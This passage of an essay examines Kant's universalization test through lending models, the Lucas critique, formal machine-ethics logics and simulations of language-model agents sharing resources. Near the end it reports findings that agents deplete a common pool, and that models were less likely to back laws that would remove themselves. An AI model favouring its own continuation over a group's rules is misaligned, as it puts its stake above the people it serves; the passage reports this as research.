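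Elijah Millgram uses a narrower maxim, which is to lie about repayment whenever you need a loan you cannot repay. Universal adoption of this maxim brings in borrowers who would otherwise have stayed away, or admitted that they could not repay and been refused, but it does not turn anyone who could have repaid into a defaulter. How far q rises depends on how many of these new borrowers there are.

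Two invented towns show how much the wording can matter. In the village, most borrowers are short of money, but they must keep living near their lenders, so they seldom gain by cheating. In the port, most applicants are prosperous merchants, but many could sail away with the money. Each town has a hundred applicants, and honest borrowers will pay up to 25% interest.

| Make a false promise of repayment... | Village | Port |
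|---|---|---|
| when in need | 70 lie; the lender needs 233%; lending stops | 15 lie; the lender needs 17.6%; lending continues |
| whenever it pays | 12 lie; the lender needs 13.6%; lending continues | 60 lie; the lender needs 150%; lending stops |

In the village, lending continues if everyone adopts "whenever it pays" but ends if everyone adopts "when in need", even though "whenever it pays" sounds like the worse principle. In the port, the results are reversed. If lenders have no other defence against liars, a maxim passes the practical test wherever lending continues, so each maxim passes in one town and fails in the other.

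Sesardić makes a similar point against Singer. People would go on keeping many of their promises to friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues, because it would not usually suit them to break those promises. But he also describes a borrower who repays a small loan, with high interest, to win the lender's trust, and later absconds with a much larger sum. Some of the 88 villagers who repay may be waiting for a loan that is worth stealing, in which case the lender cannot rely on this year's q to predict next year's.

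A maxim can also fail even if few people ever act on it. Swoyer notes that one could adapt Kant's argument to show that nobody may make a false promise to save innocent lives. Suppose a kidnapper will release a child if her father promises not to call the police. Such promises are a tiny share of all promises, but they are the only ones kidnappers care about. If every parent in this position lied, kidnappers would stop believing them, and the lie would no longer free the child. The father's maxim therefore fails for the same reason as the needy borrower's. Swoyer thinks Kant might have accepted this result, though most people would not.

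### Lending without trust

Lenders who no longer accept promises might stop lending or, as Korsgaard allows, find another way to secure repayment. The difference matters a great deal to a town, but the liar may do equally badly in either case.

Suppose a lender can pay a fee of 10 to investigate an applicant and learn for certain whether he will repay. She lends only to the honest applicants and recovers all the fees from them, so she has to charge 0.1/(1 − q). When half the applicants are liars, she has to charge 20%, while a lender who made no checks would have to charge 100%. If honest borrowers will pay up to 25%, lending with checks survives until q exceeds 60%, compared with 20% without them. Because no liar gets a loan, the false-promise maxim fails on the practical reading even though lending survives. A forecaster who checks only whether lending survives may therefore pass a maxim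 that ought to fail.

Checking also becomes cheaper than trusting once q exceeds 10%. A lender who checks can then offer honest borrowers a lower rate than one who trusts, so the trusting lender loses them and is left with the liars. Lending on a promise alone could therefore end long before all lending became impossible.

Sesardić argues that a promise can bring in money without any trust. His examples include lenders who rely on courts or threats, and a psychologist who studies how rarely people keep their promises by lending money to anyone who promises to return it and recording how few do. The psychologist example refutes the claim that a lender must believe the promise, but it is hard to see who would pay for enough of these studies to supply every needy borrower.

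Scholars dispute whether these unbelieved assurances are still promises. The Kant scholar Henry Allison holds that a promise nobody would believe would not count as one. O'Neill says that if the listener knew the promiser did not intend to perform, it would be as though there had been no promise. Sesardić replies that an insincere promise creates an obligation even when the listener knows it is insincere, and that a dictionary definition of "promise" covers any legally binding declaration that gives someone a right to claim performance. He adds that it hardly matters whether the assurance is called a promise, because Kant had to show that the borrower would not get the money.

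Parfit draws a weaker conclusion than Kant's, that the practice of "morally motivated, trust-involving promises" would end. Sesardić dismisses this as a truism, since if everyone broke promises whenever it was in their interest, nobody would be keeping them from moral motives. He also thinks it irrelevant to Kant, who needed to show that no kind of promise would let the liar get money by deception. But Parfit's conclusion is enough to show that a borrower who means to keep the money would fail, if the only loans left are those that lenders can enforce.

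### Lending where many people default

Nobody has observed a society in which every needy borrower lies, so the nearest evidence comes from places where many borrowers did not repay or where lenders expected them not to.

Akerlof used credit in India as one of his examples. Village moneylenders charged much higher rates than the large banks, and those rates should have attracted competitors. But an outsider who tried to undercut the moneylenders was likely to attract the borrowers who would not repay, and to lose money. The moneylender could stay in business because he knew his borrowers personally or could make them pay. This is close to the outcome in which lenders check their applicants, loans are still available but expensive, and strangers' promises are worth little.

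In 2010 the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh came much closer to general default. Microfinance companies there had lent small sums to poor households, mostly without collateral. In October the state government issued an emergency ordinance that restricted the companies, and borrowers stopped repaying on a large scale. Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan report in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (2021) that microfinance in the state halted completely. Companies that had lent heavily there also lent less elsewhere in India, because the losses had left them short of funds.

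The case is imperfect evidence about Kant's borrower. The ordinance obstructed new loans, so we cannot tell how much of the halt was due to default alone, and most borrowers had presumably meant to repay when they took the money. But the cuts elsewhere show that broken promises in one place can lead lenders in another to cut loans to honest borrowers, even if they trust those borrowers as much as before.

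### Leaving lending alive does not make the lie right

Suppose again that ten applicants in a hundred lie, that every honest borrower will pay up to 25% interest, and that lenders cannot tell who is lying. Lending continues at 11.1%. Each liar gets his 100, and each honest borrower pays about 11 to cover the loss. The maxim passes on the practical reading because it achieves its purpose when everyone adopts it, and on the logical reading because people still make and accept promises. Yet the liars have deceived their lenders and taken money at the honest borrowers' expense.

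Adding up everyone's welfare might not catch them either. As long as no honest borrower leaves, lying only moves 1,000 from one group to another, so total welfare stays the same if a unit of money is worth as much to a liar as to an honest borrower.

The verdict also depends on things that have no bearing on whether the lie is wrong. If the law capped interest at 8%, lending could continue only if q were at most 7.4%, so the same ten liars would end it and their maxim would fail. A legislature could then make the false promise permissible by raising the cap.

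The practical test checks whether the liar could succeed if everyone else adopted his maxim too. It does not cover the wrong he does to the lender, which he would do even if he were the only liar in the world. This result is less of a problem for Hooker and Kim than for most, because a plan that passes their universalization test must still maximize utility and respect other people's autonomy.

Kant also offers the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. The liar uses the lender as a means by getting her to agree to a loan when she is really making a gift. Korsgaard observes that when Kant sets out the duties of virtue in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he mostly relies on this formula rather than the Formula of Universal Law. But as Swoyer notes, Kant believed that the two formulas were equivalent and that he could derive specific duties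 from universal law alone. If the false promise passes one formula and fails the other, they are not equivalent.

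## How a mistaken model gives a wrong verdict

Suppose again that ten in a hundred loan applicants are liars. Their maxim passes if lenders can charge up to 25% interest but fails if the law caps interest at 8%. A machine with the wrong figure for the cap could state the maxim well, universalize it correctly and reason without error, and still reach the wrong verdict. "Wrong" here means that a correct forecast would have led to a different verdict, whether or not anyone is to blame.

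### Errors in facts, rules and numbers

Some models give a wrong verdict because they lack a fact. Olson's logic forbids Karli to murder Jan for a job only because somebody has entered the fact that another person wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, that person kills Karli. Without the fact, nobody in the universalized world has a reason to kill her, so the contradiction disappears and the logic permits the murder. Olson comments in a footnote that Karli can be quite certain that Jan, at least, wants the job. Any adult would assume this, but the program can't use the fact until somebody enters it.

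A model can also be wrong about a fact. Suppose a lending program's records still list a public fund that repays lenders whenever a borrower defaults, but the fund closed last year. The program predicts that lenders would not mind how many borrowers lied, so it lets the false promise pass.

A rule that connects particular facts can be too strong even if all the facts are correct. One example is Olson's axiom B3, that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. It gives Kant's verdict on the lying promise, but a short derivation shows that it also forbids honest promises.

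A model can also be wrong about how many people would act on the maxim. Singh mentions critics of Kant who consider a man's maxim of marrying another man to share his life with him. The only circumstance this maxim states is that the agent is a man, so the critics worry that it fails the test, because if all men married men, sexual reproduction would end. Kantians reply that the maxim should begin "When I love a man", which applies to far fewer people and passes. Singh attributes the mistake to a misreading of social context, since people generally marry for love and not just because of their partner's gender. Even the critics' version might pass the practical test, because an end to births would not stop a man from spending his life with his husband.

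The hardest error to notice is leaving out how people would adjust. Economists made this error when they used past data to predict the effects of new government policies.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized a common way of advising governments. Forecasters estimated equations for how consumers and firms had behaved, put a proposed policy into them, and calculated the result. Lucas objected that the equations summarize decisions people made under the old policy, based on what they expected at the time. A new policy changes what people expect and therefore what they decide, so the old equations may no longer hold.

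His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A seller sees the price of her goods rise but cannot tell whether only her goods have become dearer or all prices have gone up. In the former case it pays her to produce more, and in the latter it does not. Because she has to guess, she produces somewhat more whenever prices rise faster than she expected. Simplified, the model is

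output above normal = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Let *k* be 0.5, and suppose that people expect 2% inflation. In years when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above normal, and in years when it is zero, output is 1% below. A statistician who plots these years will find that each extra point of inflation goes with an extra half point of output. The pattern is real, but if the government relies on it and holds inflation at 4% permanently, sellers come to expect 4%, the difference in the brackets falls to zero, and output returns to normal.

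In the full model, *k* also depends on policy. It is proportional to

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level and σ² measures how unpredictable the general level is. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If the government makes the general level so erratic that σ² triples, the fraction falls to one quarter, because sellers now attribute most price rises to inflation and respond half as much.

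Supposing that everyone adopts a maxim is like supposing a very large change of policy. A program trained on a million real loans has learned how lenders behave when most borrowers are honest. It may have learned that lenders approve nearly everyone who has a job and asks politely. If it applies this pattern to a world in which every needy borrower lies, it will predict that the lies succeed.

A model that forecasts well can still give a wrong verdict. Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of the economic models he was criticizing and expected them to improve. But he argued that their success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of hypothetical policies, because people might keep their habits for the next few months under the old policy and still change them under a new one. Likewise, a program could predict next month's defaults almost perfectly and still be useless for Kant's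 test.

Data from a temporary episode can mislead too. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how a tax credit would affect firms' equipment purchases, assuming that firms expected each tax change to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. He calculated that switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect predicted under that assumption, because firms would hurry to buy while it lasted. Rawls asks people to imagine the universal lying as permanent. The wave of defaults in Andhra Pradesh may therefore be a poor guide to its effects, since lenders can behave differently when they expect a crisis to pass than when they expect it to last.

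Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour itself varies with the policy. He thought forecasting could still work this way if the policy was a stable rule that people understood. If a government acts without any announced pattern, people work out what it is doing only gradually, and nobody can predict how they will respond.

Rawls's version of Kant's test meets this condition because it stipulates that everybody in the universalized world knows the law and that the law never changes. In that respect, the universalized world should be easier to forecast than the effects of an improvised budget. But Lucas hoped to estimate people's responses from past data, and there are no such data for universal lying because no society has ever made it an announced rule.

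### What one false promise does in Olson's logic

Karli's false promise fails in Olson's logic before anybody universalizes her maxim, because under B3 her own lie is enough to end belief in promises. Olson does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the printed rules. Acting on her maxim entails making the false promise (R5). By B3 nobody believes the promise, and by B2 only a believed promise brings in money, so she gets none. But acting on her maxim also entails that the promise does bring her the money (R6). Whoever wills something also wills whatever it entails (R3), so Karli wills both that the promise brings her the money and that it doesn't, which R2 rules out.

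This derivation applies a rule about promises to a false promise, as Olson's own proof does. It does not use the universal law or B1, the fact that somebody else wants travel money, so the machine would give the same verdict even if a programmer deleted the universalization step.

Now suppose that Karli sincerely promises to repay Jan, again to get travel money. Somewhere in the world, Bob has made a false promise to repay a loan. By B3, nobody believes promises to repay, so by B2, Karli's honest promise will not get her any money.

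These are now facts about her world, and the logic lets such facts become part of what she wills. The murder proof relies on this. It first derives that a rival will kill Karli, so murdering Jan will not get her the job, and then treats that result as something Karli has willed. By the same reasoning, the honest promiser wills that her promise not bring her money, although her maxim commits her to willing that it does. The logic therefore forbids the honest promise. Because the logic has no tenses, one lie at any time is enough to produce this verdict, and the real world has many people like Bob.

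Treating facts as things the agent wills causes trouble even without B3. Suppose somebody adds the fact that Karli has no travel money. The logic then implies that she wills that she has none. But acting on her maxim entails that she makes the promise and that the promise gets her the money, so she also wills that she has some. The same contradiction arises for any purpose the agent has not yet achieved, so adding a true and relevant fact makes the logic forbid nearly every maxim worth acting on. In standard modal logics, the rule corresponding to R3 covers only what logic alone can prove, but Olson applies it to ordinary facts such as B1. Adding times to the logic might help, since Karli lacks the money now and wants to have it later.

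B3 itself is easier to repair. The new axiom could be that people stop believing promises to repay if *everyone who wants travel money* makes false ones. Under Karli's universal law, everyone who wants travel money does so. Her false promise therefore still fails, and showing this now requires the universal law. Her honest promise passes despite Bob, unless the facts include everyone who wants travel money making false promises.

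This repair needs only "all" and "some", not the "few" and "most" that Olson plans to add. The new axiom may still be too strong, because lenders who had learned to distrust travellers might go on believing a merchant who wanted money for a ship.

### Permission by default

In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the known facts once the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law. A machine with no facts about people will derive few contradictions, so it will permit nearly everything.

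A further rule makes a maxim impermissible if the logic cannot prove it permissible. This rule doesn't catch a maxim that passes only because facts are missing, since finding no contradiction counts as proof that the maxim is permissible. The table shows the verdict after deleting one background fact and keeping the others.

| Karli's maxim | Deleted fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False promise for travel money | Somebody else wants travel money | Impermissible |
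| False promise for travel money | People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones | Permissible |
| Murdering Jan for a job | Somebody else wants to be hired over Karli | Permissible |
| Never helping, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure | Permissible |
| Never helping, to have leisure | Nobody survives without help | Permissible |

Only the first verdict still holds, because it rests on the short derivation above. Anyone who wanted a more lenient machine could give it less information.

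Singh's central axiom prohibits maxims that are not universalizable, but it does not make the others permissible. Isabelle therefore needs a separate proof to establish that an act is permissible, and if facts are missing, it should normally find no proof either way. This is safer than Olson's arrangement, because a person can see that the machine has reached no verdict and look for the missing fact.

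The proof about the murderer at the door seems to be an exception. It does not use its three assumptions about belief because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. That weakness would be a good reason to call the lie permissible in Olson's logic, but not in Isabelle, where failing to prove that a lie is prohibited does not prove that it is permissible.

The other two assumptions cited in the printed proof are that Bill's own maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door in every possible world. Neither concerns what Bill would believe if everyone lied to murderers. So the permission must come from the way Singh defines the maxims or from assumptions that contradict each other, as they probably do in her proof about jokes. Either way, it doesn't depend on a forecast. If someone added the assumption that murderers had learned to expect lies, the old proof would still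 be valid, and Isabelle would still accept it as showing that the lie is permissible.

### One forecast, two opposite mistakes

Suppose a village keeps a shelf where people leave food for anyone who is hungry. A program predicts that donors would give up if they found the shelf empty every evening, when in fact they would bring more.

Dana's maxim is to take a meal from the shelf when she is hungry and has no money. The program wrongly predicts that if everyone did this, the shelf would be empty each evening, donors would stop giving, and hungry people would get nothing, so it forbids a harmless maxim.

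A grocer's maxim is to load everything on a free shelf that donors stock into his van each evening, so that the shelf closes and people have to buy from him. The program predicts that if every grocer did this, the donors would give up and the shelf would close. The grocer would get what he wanted, so his maxim passes the practical test. With a correct forecast it would have failed, because the donors would have kept filling the shelf.

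The program makes the same mistake about the donors in both cases. The mistake counts against Dana because she needs the shelf to stay open, and in favour of the grocer because he needs it to close.

Most maxims that Kantians discuss, like Dana's, depend on a practice surviving. The liar needs the practice of promising to continue, and the thief needs property to exist. For such maxims, a machine will be too strict if it predicts collapse too readily and too lenient if it predicts survival too readily. But a designer cannot make the machine cautious about every maxim just by having it lean toward predicting collapse, because that would make it too lenient with people who want to destroy a practice.

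### Checking a verdict before relying on it

A designer can vary the assumptions and see whether the verdict changes. Singh's tools already support part of this check. Isabelle lists the facts that a proof used, so she knows where to start. She can also delete an assumption and use Nitpick to search for a case in which the remaining assumptions hold but the verdict does not. If the case looks realistic, she knows that the verdict depends on the deleted assumption.

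Counterexamples can be very artificial. When Nitpick showed that the Formula of Universal Law does not follow from the base logic, its counterexample contained one person and one possible world. That settles the logical question, but a designer would learn little about lenders from it.

The list of facts can also mislead, because it describes one proof and there may be another. Olson's printed proof about promising uses B1, but the verdict stays the same without B1. To be thorough, a designer would have to try keeping and dropping assumptions in different combinations. Ten assumptions give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. She would also be testing only the assumptions somebody had thought to write down.

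Varying the numbers in a model can also miss the problem Lucas described. Even a perfect estimate of people's past behaviour would give a wrong prediction if the behaviour changed with the policy. In the inflation example, suppose the statistician is unsure of *k* and tries every value from 0.4 to 0.6. Every version predicts that 4% inflation will permanently raise output, with increases ranging from 0.8% to 1.2%. The prediction looks robust, but the true long-run effect is zero.

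The machine could instead attach a confidence level to its verdict, but it is hard to find a meaningful level for a world so unlike ours. Lucas discusses a forecasting method by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the numbers in the equations drift at random from one period to the next. It gives good short-term forecasts because it relies mainly on recent data and adjusts after each error. Over longer periods, the drift accumulates. Lucas points out that small short-run errors are compatible with infinite variance, or unlimited uncertainty, in the model's long-run predictions. Rawls's settled state is a long-run prediction, so an accurate confidence level for it might be close to zero.

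Even if the machine has a well-founded confidence level, somebody must still decide how confident it must be before it permits an action. Suppose it is 80% confident that restaurants would keep honouring bookings if everyone reserved several tables. If wrongly permitting the practice would be ten times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the machine should permit it only when its confidence exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, so 80% is not enough. To choose the ratio of ten, the designer has to weigh good and bad outcomes, which Kant's test was supposed to make unnecessary.

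Third, the machine could run several plausible models and withhold its verdict when they disagree about whether the act would achieve its purpose. Other disagreements do not matter. If one model predicts that lenders would refuse all needy borrowers and another predicts that lenders would investigate each applicant, the liar gets no loan in either case, so the machine can safely forbid the lie.

Lucas recommends something similar for governments. He thinks no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, and that economists should compare only policies that follow known rules.

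A government economist can decline to answer, but someone deciding whether to act must either act or not. Olson treats omissions as causes, arguing that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally. If a rescue robot stays where it is until its models agree, the child may drown. So the designer has to choose what the machine does while it has no verdict, and that choice will sometimes be wrong too.

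She also has to decide which models are plausible. If she admits every model that anyone proposes, an eccentric one will block almost every verdict, but models that are all built in the same way may agree because they share a mistake. Economists had used most of the major forecasting models of Lucas's time to test whether a permanent change in inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. All the results contradicted this idea, but Lucas argued that they were irrelevant because none of the simulations let people's expectations change with the policy.

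## Can machines predict the universalized world?

Lucas's forecasters had records of real economies to learn from, but a machine that applies Kant's test has to describe a society in which nobody has ever lived. In the systems described so far, people supply most of that description by typing in axioms or asking shop owners what they would do.

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser raised an early doubt about whether a machine could do this work. They pointed out that it would need to know a great deal about psychology and society before it could apply the test. In the case of lending, for example, the machine would need to know how lenders, honest borrowers and courts behave now, and how each would change once lying became normal.

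### Imagination and pattern recognition

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, raised a similar doubt about Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's proposal. Their formula depends on what an agent can rationally believe, so a machine applying it would need some conception of belief and rationality, and would have to recognize which considerations an agent takes to justify an act. McDonald thought the systems of the time could do neither. In the watch case, the machine must also conceive of a world where everyone has the thief's plan. He called this a kind of imagination, far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks were good at, and suspected that the approach might require more than AI could ever do.

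Kim and colleagues could reply that a survey of shop owners supplies the evidence, so their machine does not have to imagine anything. But then the shop owners have to imagine a world where everyone steals. Kim and colleagues also suggest using machine learning, but then McDonald's doubt applies again.

McDonald wrote in spring 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his description of what machines could do is now out of date. A current language model can easily write a coherent account of a town where everyone steals watches, including the glass cases and security guards. He also mentions in passing that neural networks that usually perform well can fail badly on certain inputs, and this worry is less dated. A world in which everyone has adopted the same bad maxim is a very unusual input, so a model's description of it may be wrong even if it is fluent.

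### A fishery run by language models

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models manage a shared resource better when they consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The idea came partly from Levine and colleagues' work on how people judge such cases.

In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery has collapsed and the run ends. Otherwise it ends after twelve months. The agents' instructions include the doubling rule and the goal of earning as much as possible in the long run.

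The agents can safely catch 10 tons each, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. If each agent takes 11 tons instead, the lake starts the second month with 90 tons, the third with 70 and the fourth with 30, which is less than the agents want to catch.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote two scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. They ran each model five times in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Most models never lasted the year in any scenario.

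The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, the sentence was "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with F replaced by the sustainable limit. The table shows some of the fishery results.

| Model | Average months survived, without the sentence | With it | Runs lasting the full year, without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
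| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 0% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 | 12.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 12.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 12.0 | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 100% | 100% |

On average the sentence added four months, leaving out the cases that already lasted the full year. (The researchers did not test Claude 3 Opus with it because of the cost.)

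### What the agents still had to work out

The added sentence gives the agents most of the forecast, since it states the limit and what happens if everyone exceeds it. They still have to see that a shrinking stock of fish will eventually run out, guess whether the others will hold back, and decide to hold back themselves. But in the case of promising, the hard part is predicting how lenders would respond if everyone lied, and the added sentence contains the corresponding prediction about the fish.

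GPT-4o's catches suggest that it used the sentence mainly as information. Without the sentence, GPT-4o kept the fish from running out but was too cautious, and each agent caught about 71 tons over the year out of a possible 120, compared with about 117 when the sentence was included. Learning the exact limit might lead a cautious agent to catch more, whereas a moral reminder about overfishing should not.

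Piatti and colleagues compare runs with and without the sentence. To test whether the thought about everyone matters, they would also need runs in which the agents learned only that 10 tons each was sustainable.

The researchers tested prediction on its own. In one set of 150 problems, a model calculates the sustainable catch assuming that everyone takes the same amount. In another, it must estimate for itself how much the others will take. Models that scored higher also sustained the resources for longer. Scores on the first set accounted for 76% of the variation in survival time, and scores on the second accounted for 82%. This fits the researchers' explanation that most agents fail because they cannot mentally simulate the long-term effects of greed. But stronger models tend to be better at many things, so the correlation does not establish that better forecasting caused the longer survival.

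These problems come closer than anything else in GovSim to scoring a model's description of the universalized world. Kant's example is much harder, because nobody can give a machine a rule for how lenders would respond. In these problems, the instructions include such a rule for the fish, and the rest is arithmetic.

### Later models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setting and largely confirmed the results. It also tested newer models. DeepSeek-V3 sustains the fishery for the full year with or without the added sentence, while the sentence extends GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to twelve. Without the sentence, each of the five GPT-4o-mini agents takes 20 tons in the first month, which divides the lake fairly but leaves no fish to breed.

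Curvo and colleagues then kept the mathematics the same but replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and agents have to give something up to remove it. Of the eleven models tested in both settings, three lasted the full year in every run of the fishery, and eight did so in every run of the house. If the agents had been working out where everyone's behaviour would lead, the change of story should have made little difference. The researchers suggest that the models try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also noticed that agents in the house talked about taking turns, as people do with chores. A model that has learned this habit from its training data can keep the house clean without predicting what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

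Two studies from 2026 use related games. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) has four agents draw money from a pool that doubles like the fish stock in GovSim. When the agents have equal power, GPT-5, o3 and three other models last all twelve rounds in every run, and o4-mini does so in 40% of runs. These results may not reflect progress since GovSim, because one of the three other models is GPT-4o-mini, which emptied Curvo and colleagues' lake in a month. Borah's rules also give agents less to gain from taking more. Each agent earns a share of whatever remains in the pool, so an agent that takes another 3 dollars gains 1 point and immediately loses 0.75.

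Borah also tried a version in which one agent is a king, who chooses last and may take everything that is left. GPT-5 then survived in none of its five runs. The pool grows by the same rule as before, so the king probably changed the agents' incentives rather than their understanding of overuse. Because an agent can foresee a collapse and still cause it, survival figures are a poor measure of how well a model predicts.

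*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) returns to the lake simulation with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. An agent must now leave if it cannot cover the 7 units it needs each round from its catch or savings. In the standard version, the lake can supply 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35, yet just 72.5% of runs last all twelve rounds. When the agents can pass laws, 85% do.

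Neither set of figures comes from runs with the universalization sentence, so we cannot tell from them whether newer models still benefit from it. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with models released in 2026.

Rehm's agents write their laws as short computer programs. Before a vote, software runs each law on a copy of the current state and shows the voters what it would do. This preview has the problem that Rawls had with the first week of universal lying. If a law removes a member only in some future crisis, the preview shows nobody leaving. In a controlled test, voters approved a removal law 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal came later. Showing them the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the removal in their own words. So a model can state a consequence correctly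 and still give it little weight, and a designer cannot assume that a model's verdict depends on its forecast, even when the forecast is good.

### Forecasting people

All of these agents are language models, so the simulations show how language models behave under a rule, but Kant's test requires lenders and borrowers who behave like people.

There is some evidence that language models can predict people's answers. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments whose results were still unpublished, which the model had to predict rather than remember because it could not have read about them.

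Predictions can correlate highly with real effects, however, and still get their size wrong. If every predicted effect were twice as large as the real one, the correlation would still be perfect. That hardly matters when comparing which of two messages is more persuasive, but it matters a great deal when a practice has a breaking point. In the earlier lending model, that point was 20% liars. If 12% of applicants would really lie and a language model predicts 24%, it gives the wrong verdict.

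Tiancheng Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result with *SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets of human behaviour, including moral decisions and economic choices. The best model they tested scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the distribution of people's answers. Models did especially poorly on questions where people disagree. A forecaster of lending has to predict such differences correctly, since lending unravelled in the earlier example because some honest borrowers would pay more than others.

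Simulated societies often leave such differences out. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation, and it gives every member of a team the same model. This sensibly keeps differences in ability from affecting the results. But if a town's lenders were all copies of one lender, they might all stop lending on the same day, while a real town would have a few stubborn or gullible people still lending.

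Both studies of human behaviour also concern people in the world as it is. A survey experiment changes one thing, such as the wording of a message, and records the immediate reaction. To predict the universalized world, a model has to predict how people would keep adjusting to repeated losses until their behaviour settled. Borah and Rehm run societies under new rules for several rounds, but the citizens are language models, so the survival figures do not show whether people would have done the same.

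### Has anyone tested the forecast directly?

No study seems to have given language models a Kantian maxim, asked them to describe the universalized world, and scored the description separately from the verdict. Tests of moral reasoning mostly measure the answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that models tend to favour good consequences and avoiding harm. It also reports that models' scores for advanced reasoning on the Defining Issues Test, which builds on Kohlberg's theory of moral development, drop substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt. According to the review, this is consistent with matching the form of a good answer instead of reasoning from principles.

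Kant's examples would make a bad test. A language model was probably trained on the *Groundwork* and many student essays about it, so it can reproduce the conclusion that universal lying would end promising rather than predict it. The model has less to copy when asked about Nadia's restaurant bookings, but it may still have learned that the expected answer to such questions is that the practice collapses. A fair test would therefore need some practices that survive universal adoption, such as the village food shelf.

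In Kwon and colleagues' queueing experiment, separate groups of people gave the forecasts and the verdicts. Researchers could test a language model in the same way, asking for its forecasts in one conversation and its verdicts in another. If its forecasts were wrong but its verdicts matched people's, the verdicts would not be based on the forecasts.

### Checking a forecast of a world that nobody observes

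Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of universal false promising will never be tested against what happens, so any check on it has to be indirect.

Researchers could test the machine on practices that did collapse, such as microfinance in Andhra Pradesh. If the event is in the machine's training data, a correct answer may be recall rather than prediction, so they would have to use events that happened after the training ended. They would also need cases where people broke the rules and the practice survived, because a machine that always predicted collapse would do well if tested only on collapses. Historians and journalists write less about those cases.

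Even a fair selection of cases mostly shows what happens when some people break the rules. In the lending example with different groups of borrowers, nine liars in a hundred drove nobody away, but ten ended lending. A machine could predict perfectly what happens with three, five or nine liars and still fail to predict that a tenth would end lending.

Laboratory games avoid part of this problem because researchers can make everyone in the game adopt the maxim. They could pay volunteers to act as lenders and borrowers, and instruct every borrower who draws a "short of money" card to promise repayment and then keep the loan. They could also announce this instruction to the lenders, as Rawls requires. The machine would predict how many lenders would still be lending in the tenth round, and the researchers would count them.

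Only this check produces a small universalized world. But the volunteers know the game ends in an hour, and they have no courts and no reputation to protect afterwards unless the researchers add them. A machine that predicts the game well has passed a real test, but a much easier one than predicting a town.

It is also hard to keep the human game and the simulated one the same. Borah's design should allow a comparison with people because it follows an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), but it takes its twelve rounds from GovSim. If the agents behaved differently from the people, the difference could come from the rules as well as from the agents.

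Researchers can test a machine's consistency without observing any society, by presenting the same problem as two different stories and checking whether its prediction changes. In GovSim, which has three mathematically identical scenarios, GPT-4-turbo lasted the year in every fishery run, none of the pasture runs and 20% of the pollution runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents have only one quantity to think about, whereas the other stories involve two, such as grass and sheep. These figures measure behaviour, but the same comparison would work for forecasts. A machine whose forecast changes with the story must be wrong at least once, though a machine whose forecast stays the same may be wrong every time.

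Finally, a designer could ask several models and trust the forecasts they agree on. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Models from different companies can also share other tendencies. Rehm's eight models came from four providers, and seven of them were less likely to vote for their own law when the preview showed it removing them than when it removed someone else. A designer would learn more from agreement between methods that work differently, such as a language model, a simple lending model like the one above, and a group of experienced lenders who know what they did the last time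 borrowers stopped paying.
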